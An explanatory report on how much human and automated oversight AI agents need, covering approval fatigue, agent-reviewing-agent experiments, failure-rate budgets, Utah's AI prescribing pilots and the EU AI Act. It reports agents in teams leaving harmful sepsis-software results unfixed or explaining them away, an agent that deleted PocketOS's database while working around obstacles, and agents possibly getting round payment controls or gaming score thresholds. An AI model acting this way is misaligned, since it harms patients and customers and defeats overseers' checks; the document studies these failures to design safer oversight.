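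The agent can also stop and ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to ask for approval 11% of the time. If an agent asked at the right moments, the person wouldn't have to watch for them, but an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

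Approval may become a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that need a person's approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. The approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests. If four requests in 100 were dangerous, a user who rejected seven might have rejected all four dangerous ones or none of them.

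Cursor, which makes the coding agent involved in the PocketOS incident, now has an AI classifier review actions that need judgement, and the classifier blocks about 4% of them. If those blocks are roughly right, a person reviewing the same actions by hand would see a bad one about once in 25 requests. People in search experiments miss many targets when targets are that rare.

A company would need more than usage records to measure how much attention people lose as failures become rarer. It could plant known failures in 20% of its agents' results for some checkers and 2% for others, then compare the share of planted failures that each group misses.

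### Whether agents can check agents

It seems natural to give the checking to another agent, because software doesn't get bored. Bainbridge similarly concluded that industrial plants need automatic alarms because people can't watch for unlikely problems, and that someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of having agents check one another. In the main experiment, a manager agent split a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least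 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

A single agent usually protected patients, but teams of the same model often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour on one task was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

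Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. No part counted as finished until its reviewer approved it. In some teams, they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but this helped no more reliably.

The records suggest why. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often than a single agent did, so they discovered its harmful results less often. When they did discover them, they were less likely to fix them, and more likely to leave them to another agent or explain them away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested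 the system, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Advantage in sepsis cases caught | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the system's safety requirements, before dividing the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test the whole system. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks.

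Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for the sepsis task, though the estimate compares runs where agents happened to test the system with runs where they didn't. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and each team consisted of copies of one model. The tasks also measured how agents handle a conflict between two goals rather than how well they spot a plain mistake. An independent agent that checks finished work might do better than these reviewers, who each saw part of a shared job.

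The experiment gives a reason to distrust a chain of reviewers who each approve one part. It is probably better to make one agent responsible for testing the finished result and allow it to reject or repair that result. Copies of a model can still share blind spots, so this agent should ideally use a different model from the other agents.

A checking agent can also make a person's job easier by raising the share of failures among the results they read. Suppose a checking agent flags 50 of 1,000 results from the invented agent with a 98% success rate, including 16 of the 20 failures. A person who reads only the flagged results will find that almost one in three is a failure. If that keeps the person's miss rate at 10%, they will miss one or two of the flagged failures. Together with the four that the checking agent didn't flag, about six failures will get through, compared with eight when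 the person reads all 1,000 results and misses 40% of the failures. Most of the six were never flagged, so someone still has to read a sample of the results the checking agent passed.

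## Setting reliability requirements for each degree of autonomy

A company that knows what share of an agent's failures its checkers miss can work out how often the agent may fail. It starts from the loss it is willing to bear in a month or a year:

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable loss per period / (runs per period × cost per failure × share of failures that do harm)

The last factor is the share that nobody stops in time, which is 100% if nobody checks.

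Suppose a company gives an agent two jobs of 1,000 runs a month each, and will accept an average loss of $2,000 a month from each job. In the first job, the agent updates customers' addresses. A wrong address costs $200 in lost goods, but anyone who notices it before the next delivery can correct it for almost nothing. In the second job, the agent pays suppliers. A payment to the wrong account costs $20,000, and the company can't get the money back. In both jobs, a person who reviews the runs catches 90% of the mistakes.

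| What the person does | Addresses: share that do harm | Highest acceptable failure rate | Payments: share that do harm | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action first | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Checks every result afterwards | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Checks a 10% sample afterwards | 91% | 1.1% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Nothing | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0.01% |

For addresses, the reliability requirement hardly matters while a person reads every result. For payments, the requirement becomes ten times stricter when the person checks after the payment instead of before it, because a late check finds the mistake but doesn't recover the money.

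By the rule of three, confirming that the failure rate is at most 10% takes 29 runs without a failure. Confirming a rate of at most 0.01% takes 29,956, or two and a half years of payments. The company would do better to reduce another term in the formula, the cost of a mistake. If it capped unapproved payments at $200, a mistaken payment would cost no more than a wrong address, and a 1% failure rate would be good enough.

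In practice, the person who approves payments may catch less than the 90% of mistakes assumed in this example, because people tend to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. If that person caught only 60%, the highest acceptable failure rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.025%.

The formula also covers only average losses. An average loss of $2,000 a month means a single $20,000 loss about every ten months. A company that could not survive one such loss should limit the chance of even one. With 12,000 unchecked payments a year, keeping that chance below 1% a year would require a failure rate of at most about one in 1.2 million runs.

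How much loss is tolerable depends on who bears it, and no calculation can settle the question. A company that counts only its own losses will accept too many failures if most of the harm falls on its customers.

### Safety targets in engineering

Aviation regulators used similar reasoning to set their target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed new designs one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

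A company also has to divide its allowance among the kinds of failure an agent can cause. If the payments agent could leak bank details or delete invoices as well, the $2,000 a month would have to cover all three kinds.

Less severe aircraft failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is one per ten million flight hours for a hazardous failure condition and one per 100,000 for a major one.

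The industrial standard IEC 61508 grades protective equipment by safety integrity level (SIL). An example of such equipment is a valve that shuts off a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. For equipment that rarely has to act, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
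| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose the level by comparing how often the dangerous situation arises with how often they can tolerate the harm.

### How far the analogy holds

An AI agent receives open-ended requests, and its provider may replace its model at any time. A flight computer, by contrast, has a written specification, engineers can list most of the ways it can fail, and its software stays the same until someone certifies a new version.

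Rabanser and colleagues argue that measurement should go ahead without the fixed operating conditions that these standards rely on, because software engineers were counting defects long before they had formal models of reliability. This is a good argument for comparing agents but a weaker one for certifying them, because certifying an agent means giving assurance about failures that nobody has seen yet.

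DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous development and checking when a failure would be more severe, and developers must trace the code back to written requirements. It assigns no failure rate to a program, and aviation doesn't measure one-in-a-billion failure rates in software. Agent developers can't copy the standard's approach, because a language model's behaviour comes from training, not from code written to meet a requirement.

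Safety integrity levels transfer better because they apply to the protective equipment rather than the whole plant. For the payments agent, the equivalent of the valve is a small program that allows payments only to approved accounts. Such a program has a fixed specification and few ways to fail.

Suppose the agent attempts a wrong payment in 1% of its runs. To reduce completed wrong payments to 0.01% of runs, the program must block 99 in 100 of those attempts, which is about what SIL 2 requires. The company could support the 1% figure with 299 runs in which the agent attempts no wrong payment, and the 99-in-100 figure by testing the program on 299 different wrong payments and finding that it blocks them all. Together, these take about 600 tests instead of 29,956.

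The saving assumes that the agent is no more likely than chance to attempt the payments that the program would miss. That assumption fails if the agent looks for ways around obstacles, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore recommends a checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. It also recommends keeping irreversible actions behind such controls until they have been proven in real use.

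### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of how physicians' oversight loosens:

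| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

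The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Accounts of the schedule differ, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and weekly samples in the third.

If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the rule of three puts the rate of serious harm below about 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the limit is 0.6%. But the first stage tests the system together with two physicians, who would presumably stop a dangerous prescription, so it doesn't show how often the system alone would cause serious harm. If the 500 include the first 100, only 400 patients get their prescriptions directly from the system, which raises the limit to 0.75%.

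Disagreements with physicians measure the system's own mistakes more directly, but there will probably be some. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, the chance of no disagreements in 100 prescriptions is under 2%. A system that passed with 95 agreements in 100 could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as a preference for a different cream, but they count the same as dangerous ones toward the 95% target.

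Several kinds of harm could escape the first two stages:

- **Rare reactions.** A severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.
- **Slow harm.** If the system mistakes another skin disease for acne, the consequences may take months to appear, but the second stage may last only eight weeks. A physician who judges from the same images and answers could make the same mistake.
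- **Harm to a small group.** If the system does badly on a skin tone that 5% of patients have, only 25 of the 500 patients would test this. Even if all 25 did well, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 11%.

The third stage provides much less evidence per patient. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, finding no errors in a sample of 100 would show only that fewer than 3% were wrong, so up to 30 a month could still be wrong. Reviewing all side effects helps only if patients report them.

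The short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the reviews do. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. Even if it misjudges a patient, it can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. Most mistakes with a cream will irritate the skin or waste a few weeks, so the acceptable failure rate is much higher than it would be for a blood thinner.

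The list can't limit the harm from a missed diagnosis. Someone who believes an app is treating their acne may put off seeing a doctor about a skin cancer.

An earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions has larger review stages. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If physicians found no errors, the upper limits on the error rate would be 1.2% and 0.3%. The state's medical board objected that the system would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went out.

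The Doctronic pilot also grades incidents by severity, which a success rate doesn't measure. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the worst incident so far posed a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

### Minimum scores before an agent leaves a pilot

Rabanser and colleagues propose similar gates for agents in general. An agent would have to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety, set by the organisation, before it moved from an isolated pilot to real work. The requirements would be stricter for more autonomous agents, because a person who reviews a less autonomous agent's output can make up for some of its failures.

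They also sent the proposal to NIST, the US standards agency. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that an agent handling customers' money should have to score higher than an internal research assistant. It recommends that NIST publish guidance for each setting, much as safety integrity levels depend on how severe a failure would be.

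Such scores are useful for work that a person checks, but they are too coarse for irreversible work that no one checks. The payments agent is allowed one failure in 10,000 runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran 165 GAIA tasks five times each, for a total of 825 runs. An agent that failed once in 1,000 runs, ten times the limit, would still have a 44% chance of a perfect score on that test if its runs were independent.

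Developers can also game a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues warn that someone could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that good scores could become an excuse to release an agent too early.

A system could score higher against Utah's 95% agreement target without improving its judgement. If it passed more of its difficult patients to a physician, it would agree with physicians more often on the rest. That may be good for patients, but the score would then describe only the easy cases. Agreement could also rise if physicians saw the system's recommendation before deciding. Having them write down their choice first would prevent this.

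A developer can also pass by trying repeatedly. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of an agent, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a test based on the rule of three is 64%. An organisation should therefore record failed attempts and require a longer test after each one.

### Testing again after an update

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends documenting every change to an agent's instructions, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever the change affects, because each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If an agent can modify itself, each change it keeps should count as a repair, with a new version number and an independent test.

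A strict version of this rule would make some requirements impossible to confirm. If the payments agent got a new model every week, each version would complete only about 230 payments. Even if no version made a mistake, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate would never fall below 1.3%, however many years it had been running.

Results from before an update are still partly useful, since many updates probably leave most of an agent's behaviour unchanged. But Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are not always more reliable, so a company could rerun a saved set of tasks, including every past failure, and have a person approve the new version's first few hundred actions. The program that restricts payments doesn't change with the model, so tests of that program remain largely valid, unless the new model finds ways around it that the old one didn't.

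Records from real use reveal the effect of updates only slowly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses how often self-driving test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
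| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Even with 224 events over two years, the data can't show whether Waymo's cars were improving. Severe agent failures should be far rarer than these events, so a company could wait years to find out whether an update had made them more common.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and human oversight requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

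Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and providers must state its accuracy in the instructions. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

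Utah is more specific about what counts as oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill on clinical AI that the state published on November 24, 2026. Under the draft, "meaningful review" means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

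- reviewing a sample instead of every output
- reviewing an output that the patient already has
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork is in order, without judging the output itself
- a default in which the output takes effect unless a clinician steps in
- review by someone whose caseload is too heavy, or who lacks the time or information to judge each case

By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot has meaningful review. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's already does. The definition suits irreversible harm, where a later check comes too late, but it is stricter than necessary for mistakes that are easy to correct.

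The draft would also make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice, as if they were a health care provider. This would give companies a reason to consider harm to patients when they choose an acceptable failure rate. Nolla's current contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), already bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Ordinary law can also create liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave a customer about refunds.

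Liability may also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a system. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knew this might accept doubtful flags to be safe, which would make the human check less independent. When participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8%, so publishing a system's error rates could reduce the pressure to agree with it.

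Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

NIST has published guidance on AI risk but no required failure rates. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers AI in general. A 2026 draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, sets out four steps for evaluating an AI system: state the objectives, design tests for the setting, take the measurements and question the evidence. NIST has also asked for public comments on the security risks of agents, including harm from models that nobody has attacked or tampered with. Princeton's response to that request argues that NIST's existing frameworks don't fully cover failures of this kind.
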